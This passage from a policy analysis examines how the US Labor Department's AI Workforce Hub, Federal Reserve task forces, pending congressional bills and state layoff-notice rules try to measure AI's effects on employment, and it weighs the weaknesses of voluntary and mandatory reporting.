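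The White House ordered the hub in July 2025. By December 5, 2026, 500 days later, the hub did not appear to have published a report or a dataset. The department may have received useful data and acted on them in private, but people outside it cannot check.

### Sixteen months of preparation

The Trump administration ordered the hub in its AI Action Plan, released on July 23, 2025. FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026) reports that the plan put the Labor Department in charge, working with BLS, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The hub would publish recurring analyses, draw lessons from them for training and education policy, and plan for several possible levels of AI impact. The Department of Labor accepted the job in a press release the same day the plan came out.

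Keith Sonderling, then the deputy secretary of labor, wrote in *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan is bringing agility to America's workforce* that he planned to open the hub in January 2026. It did not open that month. In April, the department's chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, told FedScoop that it would launch in "the coming months". In June, CDO Magazine's *Labor Department to Launch AI Workforce Hub With New Economic Data Insights* (2026) still used that phrase.

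| Date | Event | Days since the Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| July 23, 2025 | The Action Plan gives the hub to the Labor Department | 0 |
| January 31, 2026 | Sonderling's planned launch month ends | 192 |
| April 28, 2026 | Stockton promises a launch in "the coming months" | 279 |
| July 10, 2026 | The hub has a web page with 41 founding partners but no data | 352 |
| August 2026 | Sonderling describes agreements with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon | About 390 |
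| December 5, 2026 | No published findings, as far as is publicly known | 500 |

Even a law, California's SB 53, went from introduction to effect in less than a year. Anthropic published four Economic Index reports during the hub's 500 days.

The Conference Board's *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing*, a briefing from a business research group, reports that on May 21, 2026, ten months after the Action Plan, the department was still working to secure agreements. Some of the delay is ordinary, because a company that wants to take part has to get its lawyers, personnel managers and engineers to agree on what it can release without exposing trade secrets or employees' records. Stockton gave another reason for taking time, to make the launch "as impactful as possible", but that would be a poor reason to hold back any data that were ready.

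Officials have also described the hub in different ways. GovCIO Media's *Labor Department's New Hub Aims to Prepare Workforce for AI* reports that Sonderling presented it in March 2026 partly as a place to find training materials and advice on the law about using AI in hiring. Stockton hoped it would become "the central source of truth for how AI is impacting work". The Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page describes it as a future "R&D lab" that will combine public and private data. These can all be parts of one project, but the department could open a website of training materials without any data from OpenAI. By April 2, 2026, the department was already listing the hub among its initiatives, so an official elsewhere could easily have assumed it was running.

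In February 2026, the department opened a public data portal with 42 of its own datasets, on subjects from unemployment claims to the price of childcare in each county.

### What the companies agreed to share

The agreements are *memorandums of understanding*, which are usually not legally binding. Their texts do not appear to be public. Most of what is known comes from an interview that Sonderling, by then acting secretary, gave Axios for *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*.

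| Question | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Which data? | How businesses use AI and where they expect adoption to go |
| How often? | No schedule, though the Action Plan asks for recurring analyses |
| Who may see them? | BLS would get more information; access for other agencies and outside researchers is unclear |
| What will become public? | "The findings", according to Sonderling; he did not specify whether that includes the data behind them |

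The partners have committed to share "data and insights", which could mean very different things. OpenAI might send a monthly table showing, for each occupation, how often people hand whole tasks to ChatGPT, or it might send a presentation about how customers plan to use its products next year. OpenAI already offers some usage data for anyone to download, and it is unclear how much more the department will get. Stockton told FedScoop that many of the companies had never shared data with the government in this way, which gives some reason to hope for more.

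The number of agreements is also unclear. Sonderling spoke of memorandums with "a lot of these tech companies", which may be far fewer than the 41 partners.

The 41 partners include five developers of AI models (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Indeed and LinkedIn can see which jobs employers advertise. UKG and Workday sell software that employers use to manage staff and pay. Ramp, which issues company cards, could show which firms pay for AI tools, and Walmart and PepsiCo could report on their own workforces. None of the partners is a labor union, although Stockton called unions a "really important stakeholder" in April.

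Anthropic was not on the list in July 2026. Sonderling did not name it in August either, but he named only four of the companies sharing data. Neither the department's page nor Sonderling's interview gives a reason, and it is not publicly clear whether Anthropic has joined since. The department can still download the Economic Index, because Anthropic lets anyone reuse it. But without an agreement, officials would have no arrangement for requesting figures for one state or one age group.

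### The design that researchers proposed

The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, published the most complete public design for the hub, *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, on December 10, 2025. The research organization GovAI also published it. According to the paper, not knowing what AI will do could leave governments unprepared for job losses and lead to shortages of skilled workers that slow AI adoption. The first source it cites for the possibility of large effects within five years is the Axios article with Dario Amodei's forecast. Amodei's warning thus helped make the case for better data inside the Labor Department as well as in the Senate.

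The design has four parts, and the hub seems to have made progress on two of them:

| Proposed part | What is known of the hub |
|---|---|
| Usage data from developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Google, under agreed standards | Four of the six were partners in July 2026, without Anthropic and xAI; no published standards |
| Employment, pay and hiring data from firms such as ADP, LinkedIn, Revelio Labs and Indeed | LinkedIn and Indeed were partners, without ADP and Revelio Labs |
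| Questions about AI in the monthly household survey, questions about AI spending in a yearly business survey, and continued AI questions in the Census Bureau's two-weekly one | Not mentioned on the hub's page |
| A voluntary committee of economists to analyze the combined data and make regular forecasts | Not mentioned on the hub's page |

The first two parts are meant to link what people do with AI to what happens to workers. The data would be linked by occupation, so nobody would have to match a person's chats to their payslip. In an invented example for customer service, AI companies see the share of conversations in which users hand over a whole task rise from 20% to 40% over six months, while payroll firms see hiring of people under 26 fall by 15%. In similar occupations where AI use hardly changed, hiring of people under 26 falls by 5%. The extra ten percentage points might then be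 an effect of AI, and an economist could test other explanations, such as interest rates.

The Stanford payroll study, the best-known of its kind, has already linked Anthropic's usage data to ADP's payroll records in much this way, but neither company was a founding partner of the hub.

The hub could still improve on that study. Usage data from several AI companies would be less distorted by the habits of one company's customers, and federal records cover far more employers than ADP does. But OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have each categorized conversations differently, so the department would need the agreed standards the proposal asks for.

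Even with better data from the same partners, linking by occupation also can't show that the firms that adopted AI were the ones that stopped hiring. It can show only that hiring fell in occupations where people use AI a lot. Showing more would require matching individual firms' AI use with their payrolls, and several partners hold data on one or the other. Many of their business customers would object to the matching, but a statistical agency with strict confidentiality rules would probably have a better chance of persuading them than a technology company would.

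The third part of the design is new survey questions, which would give the government figures that it controls. In a follow-up proposal, the Foundation for American Innovation argues that public surveys are worth the effort mainly because they keep the same definitions over time. It wants BLS to add questions about AI to the next National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, whose first round of interviews starts in 2027. These surveys follow the same people for decades, and the new group will start as adolescents. Questions about AI in the first round could help show whether people who relied heavily on AI at school found it easier or harder to get a first job in the 2030s, which neither chat logs nor job postings can show. If BLS misses the first round, it will have no starting point for that comparison.

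The committee in the fourth part would consist of independent experts and report to congressional committees and the public as well as to the Labor Department. The closest existing body is a private task force on AI and work run by NVIDIA and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank, both of which are partners of the hub. According to SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026), its members include Brynjolfsson and OpenAI's head of policy for the United States and Canada, and Senator Mark Warner is one of its four co-chairs. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) reports that the task force made 19 recommendations in its final report on December 2, some on labor data, and asked for action within 12 to 24 months. The task force may give good advice, but because one of its co-chairs is an NVIDIA co-founder, it is not the independent committee in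 the proposal.

### The agency that has to use the data

Company data would supplement the work of BLS, which is part of the Labor Department. During the pandemic, BLS had to stop collecting data in person, and response rates never fully recovered, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). The Roosevelt Institute's *Thinking Longer Term While We Wait for News* asks whether the further drop in the household survey's response rate since the 2025 shutdown is a sign that BLS has lost too many experienced staff.

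The monthly count of jobs comes from a separate survey of employers, which BLS revises when fuller records arrive. According to Advisor Perspectives, the revisions added 1.9 million jobs for 2021 and removed more than a million for each of 2024 and 2025. It argues that with accurate figures the Federal Reserve would probably have raised interest rates sooner in the first case and cut them sooner in the second. A revision of a million jobs a year averages over 80,000 a month, so the loss of 6,000 jobs that BLS reported for November 2026 could become a gain or a much larger loss.

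Records of AI use would not fix any of this, because they don't include job counts. Data from payroll and staffing companies might help, but their customers are not representative of American employers. ADP's records, for example, show young workers in exposed occupations falling much further behind than a large Census Bureau survey does. If BLS replaced its own surveys with company records, it could no longer detect such discrepancies.

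The agency also has a political problem. In the summer of 2025, President Trump fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and accused her without evidence of rigging the data. Economists across the political spectrum warned that interference could undermine confidence in the figures. Sonderling agrees that "a lot of people don't trust BLS anymore", but he blames a large downward revision, published after the 2024 election, that showed weaker job growth under President Biden. The agency routinely corrects its early estimates, so the revision is not evidence of manipulation, though its timing was bound to make some people suspicious.

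BLS went about a year without a Senate-confirmed commissioner. In August 2026, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a longtime BLS economist, who told senators that the public needs to know that science and not politics drives the agency's decisions. Matsumoto's background is reassuring, but McEntarfer's dismissal showed later commissioners that they can lose their job over an unwelcome number. The hub adds another risk. If BLS endorses figures that companies produced with their own undisclosed methods, and the figures turn out to be wrong, people may trust its other statistics less too.

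Many specialists outside the agency think the whole system needs rescuing. *An economic statistical agenda for the next presidential administration and U.S. Congress* (2026), from the research group Equitable Growth, calls for a plan to save it and for new measures that fit current economic concerns.

### The Federal Reserve looks for its own data

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, depends on BLS figures when it sets interest rates. Its new chair, Kevin Warsh, questions whether traditional statistics can keep up with the economy. In June 2026, he announced five task forces to review how the Fed works, including one on data, according to the Washington Examiner's *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed*. Warsh asks the data task force to evaluate new sources and give policymakers more accurate and "actionable" information, according to the Federal Reserve's *Data Sources*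 (2026) page. The Washington Examiner's *Academics and CEOs dominate Fed advisory boards* reports that these could include private sources.

On July 9, the Federal Reserve (2026) named the group's three leaders: the economists Raj Chetty and Kevin Murphy, and Doug McMillon, a former chief executive of Walmart. Chetty is an obvious choice because he has built his career on huge datasets that follow families over decades. Rugaber (2026) points out in *Andreessen, Chetty among leaders of Fed's new task forces evaluating operations* that most of the task forces' leaders are prominent economists and business people, not longtime critics of the Fed, and that it is unclear how much they will change.

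Axios' *A different way to view the Fed* (2026) calls the data group the most interesting one to watch in the long term. The column considers asking contacts at big-box stores about sales trends imperfect but better than relying on dated BLS surveys. A large retailer can see a fall in spending within days, but not whether shoppers are spending less because an AI system has taken over their work, because their rent has gone up or because they have started shopping elsewhere.

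The cause of a hiring slowdown matters more to the Fed than to an office that pays unemployment benefits. If firms have stopped hiring because customers are buying less, lower interest rates should help. If they have stopped because AI now does the work of beginners, lower rates may push up prices without bringing those jobs back. The Fed therefore needs the kind of linked data that the hub's designers proposed. It could also act on that data faster than Congress could, since its rate-setting committee normally meets eight times a year. But the Fed can't lower rates only for one group, such as 23-year-old programmers, because its rates affect the whole economy.

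A second task force covers productivity and jobs. On the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) page, Warsh asks it to survey the pace, reach and economic impact of new technologies, including AI. All three of its leaders have ties to companies that gain from AI: the investor Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic. Through Jones, the Fed has some access to expertise from Anthropic, which was missing from the hub's partner list. The task force held a conference on November 16, and the title of *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh* (2026) indicates that Warsh opened it. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site relaying another outlet's report, says Warsh hoped most or all of the task forces would finish by year's end.

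Warsh is fairly optimistic about AI and jobs. In July, he told members of Congress that there would be more work and higher wages if AI followed the pattern of earlier technologies, according to FedScoop. He added that this shock was probably bigger than earlier ones and that he had brought in outsiders to hear their views.

### Who controls the findings

Sonderling has hedged his predictions less. As deputy secretary, he wrote that the greatest challenge from AI would probably be the speed of change, not job loss. In March 2026, he said that AI would not replace jobs and that better AI literacy would "get rid of some of the fear". In August, he told Axios that he expected AI to assist workers and create new jobs. He may well be right about the economy as a whole, where the Stanford study also finds no sign of displacement. But he oversees the hub and has told the public several times what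 he expects it to find.

The companies' interests make this worse. A pollution regulator usually has some reason to want bad news from a factory, but in the hub, the companies want to sell AI and the administration wants firms to adopt it. If either wanted to leave out a fall in junior hiring, the other would have little reason to object. A union or an independent economist might object, but the partner list includes no union and the hub has no known committee of outside experts. Tornone (2026), in *Trump taps acting Secretary Sonderling to lead DOL*, reports that Sonderling favors business-friendly rules and programs that encourage employers to audit themselves. The hub relies on similar trust in companies.

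Still, there is no evidence that the department has suppressed a finding, and some signs suggest it would publish bad news. Stockton told FedScoop that the hub would look at "increases or decreases" in demand for different jobs. More than a year after Trump fired McEntarfer, BLS reported the November job loss, even though forecasters had expected a gain. But BLS publishes its monthly figures on dates announced in advance, so people would notice a missing report. The hub has no known schedule, so outsiders could not tell whether a report was late, unfinished or withheld because its findings were unwelcome.

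A voluntary partnership also has advantages. The department could start without waiting for Congress, where several bills on AI and jobs are pending. A company that helps design a data request can explain what its records mean, while one forced to comply may send as little as it can. Some partners, such as Indeed and UKG, do not develop leading AI models and might never fall under a law written for AI companies. The Conference Board, whose members are businesses, also sees the main weaknesses: the partners may not be typical of the economy, firms where AI's effects on workers are sensitive may decline to share data, and even good data may not show whether AI caused a change.

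Voluntary sharing was a reasonable way to begin, but the main argument for it was speed, and that argument is much weaker after 500 days. The department could restore some of its strength at little expense by publishing the agreements, with trade secrets removed, and letting Matsumoto announce release dates and definitions before the companies send their next data. Officials would then find it harder to drop a table because they disliked the result.

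The administration has a practical reason to want that table, because its main response to changes in work is apprenticeships. Sonderling counted 530,000 active apprentices in August, about half of Trump's goal. Apprenticeships require employers who will take on beginners. If firms in some occupations are becoming less willing to hire them, the officials who run the program need to know which occupations those are.

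## Bills in Congress on reporting AI's effects on work

The Labor Department's hub receives only what its partners choose to send. Since November 2025, members of Congress have proposed both requiring companies to report and setting rules for those that volunteer. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require reporting, and Warner has since sponsored a bill on voluntary reporting.

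Five proposals deal at least partly with data on AI and work:

| Proposal | Who would report | What they would report | How often, and to whom | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Publicly traded companies and federal agencies; private companies that the Labor Department selects | Layoffs, hires, unfilled posts and retraining "substantially due" to AI | Every quarter, to the Labor Department | In a Senate committee since November 2025; House version introduced in June 2026 |
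| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Employers planning a mass layoff; companies that volunteer | Whether AI was a "substantial factor" in the layoff; data on AI use | With each layoff notice, to workers, states and localities; volunteers to the Labor Department, with no set schedule | Introduced in December 2025; discussed at a Senate hearing in July 2026 |
| Workforce Transparency Act | AI providers and business customers that volunteer | AI use by type of task, place and age group, and changes over time | No set schedule, to the Labor Department | In a Senate committee since April 2026 |
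| AI DATA Act | Firms in a Census Bureau survey | AI adoption and its effects on their workforce | Every quarter for ten years, to the Census Bureau | Proposed in June 2026; no later action known |
| Great American AI Act | Employers planning a mass layoff | Whether AI was a "substantial factor" in the layoff | With each layoff notice, to workers, states and localities | Discussion draft of June 2026; no formal introduction known |

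Neither chamber appears to have passed any of these bills by early December 2026. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) lists the Clarity Act's House sponsors as two Democrats and James Moylan, the Republican delegate from Guam. Delegates cannot vote on final passage, so the House version has no Republican sponsor who could vote for it. Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

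Congress has so far only encouraged BLS to evaluate AI's effect on the economy, including job losses, in a statement accompanying the 2026 budget law. In a March letter to the statistical agencies, nine senators quoted that statement and complained that federal data on AI lag well behind private data (Office of Senator Young, 2026). They suggested using the monthly survey of job openings to ask employers how many hires, postings and layoffs are directly related to AI.

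### The Clarity Act

The U.S. Senate text of the Clarity Act would require each company to report four numbers within 30 days of the end of each quarter: people laid off, people hired, posts left unfilled and people in retraining, all for reasons "substantially due" to AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would publish a summary and the underlying data, along with an analysis of the net effect every six months. The Labor Department would have 180 days to decide which private companies to include.

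The count of unfilled posts is especially valuable because the businesses Anthropic interviewed described reduced hiring more often than layoffs. But the count includes only posts that someone held in the previous quarter. A bank that planned 100 new graduate posts and then created none would have nothing to report.

Under the bill, companies would report their industry but not the occupations or ages of the workers affected. The reports might show that insurers had left 4,000 posts unfilled because of AI, but not whether those posts were for claims clerks or programmers. That would be of limited use to an official choosing which apprenticeships to fund. The bill also sets no penalty for companies that fail to report.

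### Better surveys, forecasts and layoff notices

The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* would draw on more sources. Within a year, it would add or improve questions about AI in five federal surveys, including the monthly household survey. The Labor Department could employ up to 20 specially recruited experts at a time and would have to set up an AI research hub within 90 days. The department already has a hub, set up on White House orders, but a law would make it harder for another administration to close it, at least for the four years before the requirement expires.

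The bill authorizes about $54 million over five fiscal years, a third of it for employment forecasts. It provides no extra money for the survey questions, although BLS already struggles to get households to respond.

The forecasts would cover at least 15 occupations, two, four and eight years ahead. Each would normally be a range from the 20th to the 80th percentile, so a well-calibrated forecaster's ranges should contain the true number about 60% of the time. For example, if the department forecast that between 2.4 and 2.8 million people would work in customer service in 2029, a count of 2.2 million would fall outside the range. The department would have to publish a score within 120 days of the official figures and compare it with the score of a simple benchmark, such as an extension of the past trend. The scoring formula would have to give forecasters their best average score when they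 state what they really believe.

The PREPARE Act would also change the notices that the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers to send before a mass layoff. If AI was a substantial factor, the employer would have to say so, describe the AI, estimate what percentage of the job losses it caused, and list any retraining offered beforehand. A good-faith estimate would be enough. Employers send these notices to workers, states and localities, and the bill does not require them to send copies to the federal government, so the Labor Department would have to gather the answers from the states.

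The Great American AI Act draft contains much the same requirement, along with a research hub and new survey questions. According to *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026), a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, most of the debate about the 269-page draft has concerned another part, which would block some state laws on AI development for three years. Labor advocates oppose it. The firm thought the draft was unlikely to advance before August 2026 and was watching for progress in 2027.

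The draft would also protect workers who report violations of federal law involving AI. Employees fired for doing so could win reinstatement and double back pay. This could help enforce the layoff notices, since a manager could report an employer that left AI out of a required notice. An economist who reported that their company had withheld a study of AI and jobs would probably get no protection, because withholding it would not normally break any law.

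Senator Mark Kelly's proposal, *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026* (Senator Mark Kelly's office, 2026), is more modest. It would give three existing BLS surveys an explicit basis in law. It would also require questions about AI in the Census Bureau's business survey every quarter for ten years, and an annual report combining the results. The Census Bureau already asks firms about AI, so the main gain would be continuity. Without the requirement, an agency short of money could drop the questions just as AI's effects became large enough to measure.

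### The Workforce Transparency Act, clause by clause

Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on April 30 with Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina. It is the bill closest to the interests of frontier AI companies. *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI's Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026), from Warner's office, lists four of them as backers (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), along with the Business Software Alliance, the Alliance for Secure AI, SeedAI, the SCSP Action Program and the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Meta and Amazon, partners in the Labor Department's hub, are not on the list.

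Under the bill, AI providers and their business customers can choose whether to submit figures on how people use AI, broken down by type of task, by state or metropolitan area, and by age group. The bill's examples of task types, such as writing and coding, are much broader than the individual O*NET tasks in Anthropic's index. Anthropic would therefore submit less detail on tasks than it already publishes, though figures by age would be new. None of the listed figures covers hiring, pay or layoffs.

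Companies are not allowed to submit anything they have promised to keep confidential, in contracts or in their own policies. This protects customers, but it also lets a company narrow its future submissions by changing its terms. Business customers are the most likely to have such contracts, and their use may matter most for jobs, because Anthropic's index shows far more automation in the API than on the chat website. If companies left out their business customers, the government could underestimate AI's effects on jobs.

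The bill requires the data to be at least 91 days old but doesn't say why. The reason is probably commercial, since competitors and investors could use fresh usage figures to judge how well a product is selling.

*Nobody may attribute published data to a company.* The department would combine the submissions before publishing them, so companies joining or leaving could produce false trends. Suppose only one company takes part at first, and 35% of its users' conversations are about coding. A second company then joins with four times as many conversations, of which 10% are about coding. The combined share falls to (35 + 4 × 10) / 5 = 15%, although nobody has changed how they use AI. Statisticians inside the department could correct for this, but outsiders would have to trust the correction.

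The rule might also force the department to publish very little until several companies had joined. If only one company took part, any published table would reveal its data, and if two did, each could subtract its own numbers to learn the other's.

Submissions are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people request federal records. A journalist could read the combined figures in the public database but could not obtain the original tables to check whether officials had left something out. Companies would probably refuse to share sensitive data without this protection, but the bill could have made the exemption expire after a few years, when the data would have little commercial value.

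Federal agencies may not draw an "adverse inference" against a provider or customer that chooses not to submit. This is fair to a small company that cannot afford the work. But a missing submission can be informative, especially if a company has reported for two years and stops just as its customers start automating more. Officials could presumably still conclude that the database had become less representative, but it is less clear whether they could say so if everyone knew which company had left.

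A working group led by BLS would develop a way to publish or improve labor market data that combine age and occupation, to show how AI affects entry-level workers. This may be the most useful clause in the bill, because the strongest evidence of harm concerns young people in particular occupations, and the household survey includes too few of them. The work needs no cooperation from AI companies, and BLS could start it without a new law. The bill sets no deadline for the group.

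If a participant knowingly and willfully misrepresents its data, the department can ask a court for an order against it, but the bill provides no fines.

Companies can volunteer data without a law, so the case for the bill depends on what the government would do with the data. The bill would require the Labor Department to set standard formats, keep a public database and report to Congress every year. The hub's agreements, whose texts are not public, have no known equivalent to these requirements.

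### How old the data would be

If the president signed the Workforce Transparency Act on January 1, 2027, the Labor Department would have 180 days, until June 30, to issue its rules. A company that submitted data on July 1 could include nothing more recent than April 1. Officials would therefore get their first data six months after the act became law, and the data would already be three months old.

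The lag would grow between submissions. If the company reported every quarter, its next submission, on October 1, could cover use up to July 2. Something that happened on April 2 would then take 182 days to reach officials. The act sets no deadline for updating the public database, so everyone else might wait longer.

Anthropic published each of its first six index reports within about eight weeks of the end of the period the data covered. Under the act, it could not submit the same figures to the department that quickly, but it could still publish them on its website, where officials could read them sooner.

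One advantage of the act for studying trends is that a company's first submission could cover the previous two years, so a submission in July 2027 could go back to July 2025. If several companies did this using the same categories, economists could compare changes across companies for the first time, and they wouldn't have to wait years for new data to accumulate.

The Clarity Act could be somewhat faster. If BLS published each quarter's results within 60 days of the quarter's end, a layoff on April 1 would appear by August 29, 150 days later, and a layoff on June 30 would appear within 60 days. But the wording also allows a slower schedule. Each report covers the disclosures that companies submit *during* a quarter, and companies would disclose the April 1 layoff in July. BLS could then put it in the third-quarter report, due on November 29, almost eight months after the layoff. The sponsors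 probably did not intend this, and a small amendment would fix it.

Layoff notices are faster than either, because federal law requires employers to send them 60 days before a layoff. But the PREPARE Act's questions about AI would apply only to notices issued at least a year after enactment. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, employers would first answer them in 2028.

### New York's layoff notices

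New York already asks employers about AI when they report mass layoffs. In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's labor department to collect more information about these layoffs, and in March the department added a checkbox to the layoff notice. Employers must tick the box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses, and then name the technology.

Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* reports that New York received more than 750 notices from 162 employers in almost a year, covering nearly 28,300 workers, and that none of the notices cited AI. HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026) reports that the employers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had all discussed adopting AI tools. In December 2026, Giella also reported no notices citing AI, although that count seems to cover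 only the checkbox's first year.

Employers have been much more willing to mention AI elsewhere. Giella reports that Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced job cuts nationwide, counted 142,393 cuts attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, or 21% of the total. The same share of the workers in New York's notices would be about 5,900 people, but the notices attributed no job losses to AI. That gap needs explaining, although the comparison is rough because most of the notices date from 2025, when employers cited AI less often.

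AI may really have caused almost no mass layoffs in New York. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, describes a survey of businesses in the region in which very few reported layoffs due to AI, though some had cut back hiring. This is fairly good evidence, because survey answers have no legal consequences. Arvind Narayanan, posting as random walker, cites New York's zero as a sign that companies exaggerate AI's role in public. Chief executives have a reason to exaggerate, since blaming AI for job cuts makes them sound more modern than admitting they hired too many people in 2021.

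The design of the form may also have discouraged employers from ticking the box. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) points out that the state did not amend its WARN law when it changed the form. Employers may be unsure whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, and whether AI must be the only cause or one of several. Lawyers disagree about whether employers have to answer. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) describes the checkbox as mandatory, while the employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance.

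Employers may also prefer not to admit that software has replaced workers, because they gain little by telling the state and their own staff. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) raised this problem two months before the checkbox appeared.

The form would miss much of AI's effect even if every employer answered honestly. Gutstein and Uddin explain that a mass layoff in New York means at least 250 people, or at least 25 if they make up a third of the staff at the site, so an office of 200 could dismiss 40 people without sending a notice. An employer that stopped hiring but laid no one off would not have to fill out the form either.

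New York asked employers a vague question with no clear duty to answer it, and more than 750 notices produced no information about AI. That result is therefore weak evidence about AI's effect on jobs, but it is useful evidence about reporting rules. The PREPARE Act would improve on New York's version by defining the duty in law, requiring guidance and asking for a percentage. Employers would still be reluctant to report, and the act's good-faith standard would protect those that had sincerely convinced themselves that AI played no substantial part.

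Two other states have adopted similar requirements. Connecticut's took effect in October 2026, Giella reports. California's governor signed a law on September 30 that requires employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). The law takes effect in July 2027, and the state must then publish a summary every quarter. If employers in California and Connecticut also report almost nothing, the wording of New York's form will be a less likely explanation for the lack of reports there.

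### Deciding what AI caused

GovAI's June 2026 brief, *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, reviews six bills from the year to March, including the Clarity and PREPARE Acts. It questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify workers likely to lose their jobs.

Even an honest employer might struggle to say how many posts are unfilled for reasons "substantially due" to AI. In an invented example, an insurer has 100 claims clerks. Over a year, the number of claims falls by 5%, and a new AI system lets each clerk handle 10% more of them. The insurer now needs about 86 clerks (95 / 1.1), so it does not replace the 14 who leave. Both the fall in claims and the AI system contributed to this, and the insurer may not be able to tell how many of the 14 posts to attribute to AI.

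The personnel manager could defend at least three answers:

- 14, because AI was a substantial reason for the whole hiring freeze
- 9, because the fall in claims alone would have reduced the need to 95
- 0, because the company would have frozen hiring that year anyway and bought the system to cope with fewer staff

The Clarity Act does not define "substantially due", so of two insurers in the same position, one could report 14 and the other 0. Errors in these reports would not cancel out across thousands of employers, because employers with the same incentives would tend to err in the same direction.

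Some job losses would not appear in the reports even with a perfect definition. If a bank replaces an outside call center with a chatbot, the call center lays people off because it has lost a contract. Employers in New York give "contract termination" as one reason for layoffs, and here it would be true. The bank would report no layoffs, since the workers were never its employees.

Reporting rules can also make employers less honest about why they cut jobs if admitting to automation would cost them money. National Law Review describes a New York proposal that would give workers displaced by automation a 90-day transition with continued work or pay, or a place in a retraining program. Employers that willfully broke the rules could be fined up to $10,000 a day. The proposal might help workers a great deal, but it would give employers a strong reason to blame layoffs on something other than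 automation.

### Asking for facts instead of causes

A Senate hearing on July 29, 2026, suggested a way to avoid some of these problems. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, used the hearing to promote the PREPARE Act, which they sponsor. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) quotes four witnesses, none from an AI company. Most played down the risk of mass unemployment and worried more about changing tasks and the loss of jobs in which people learn a trade.

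Liya Palagashvili, who studies labor policy at the Mercatus Center, proposed linking firms' survey answers about AI to their actual hiring and wages. She also wanted employers to add occupations to the wage records they already report. Employers would then have to report only what they know. An insurer, for example, could report that it uses AI and that it employs 86 claims clerks, down from 100. Economists could compare it with insurers that do not use AI to estimate whether AI caused the drop.

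This would add the occupations missing from the government's linked employer-employee records. It would also capture the bank that never created its graduate posts. Economists could still disagree about the results, since firms that adopt AI differ from those that don't in other ways. But disagreements over shared data are easier to resolve than differences among thousands of private judgments by personnel managers.

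The PREPARE Act would move a little in this direction by having the Census Bureau produce figures on how workers move between occupations affected by AI. The bureau would use sources such as payroll data and small pilot projects in which states add job titles to wage records. The first figures would be due 18 months after enactment, but the bureau could instead publish a report explaining why the project was impractical. Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, supported the bill but urged the senators to set common definitions first so that results from different sources would be comparable.

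Other witnesses described effects that would not show up in layoff counts or usage data for years. Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work, a group that promotes hiring people for their skills, said that companies could automate the demanding parts of junior jobs and later have no one ready to become a manager. Such a firm might report higher productivity and no job losses every quarter until its supervisors retired.

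### Voluntary or compulsory

Supporters of voluntary reporting argue that it protects privacy and trade secrets and that companies will cooperate more fully if nobody forces them. According to the Workforce Transparency Act's findings, a national framework would also reduce differences between states. The Business Software Alliance says in Warner's announcement that secure, voluntary sharing can help people understand productivity and job creation as well as AI's spread. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, supports the bill because he expects many more layoffs, but he says "we cannot stop there" and calls it a first step.

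The usual argument for mandatory reporting is that companies that volunteer are unlikely to be typical. Companies with good news have more reason to take part, and the Workforce Transparency Act forbids agencies to hold a company's decision not to take part against it. At the launch of the Clarity Act, Warner said it would show "what jobs are being eliminated" and where new opportunities were emerging, MeriTalk reports. The bill he introduced less than six months later would not collect information on either.

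New York's legislature gave final approval to the AI Labor Information Act on June 4, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Moves Toward Mandate on Disclosing AI Impact in Hiring* (2026). The bill would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year how many workers AI had displaced, how many hours it had cut or added, how many jobs it had created, and how many positions they had left unfilled because of it. New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) presents the bill as a way to decide where to invest in training before the damage is done. Governor Hochul has until the end of 2026 to decide whether to sign it, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026).

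The act covers unfilled posts and layoffs too small to require a notice, but it still relies on employers to judge whether AI was the cause. Reports are also annual, so the state might not learn about a job lost in January until the following year. National Law Review reports a suggestion that New York should instead work with AI labs, which can see changes in AI use much sooner.

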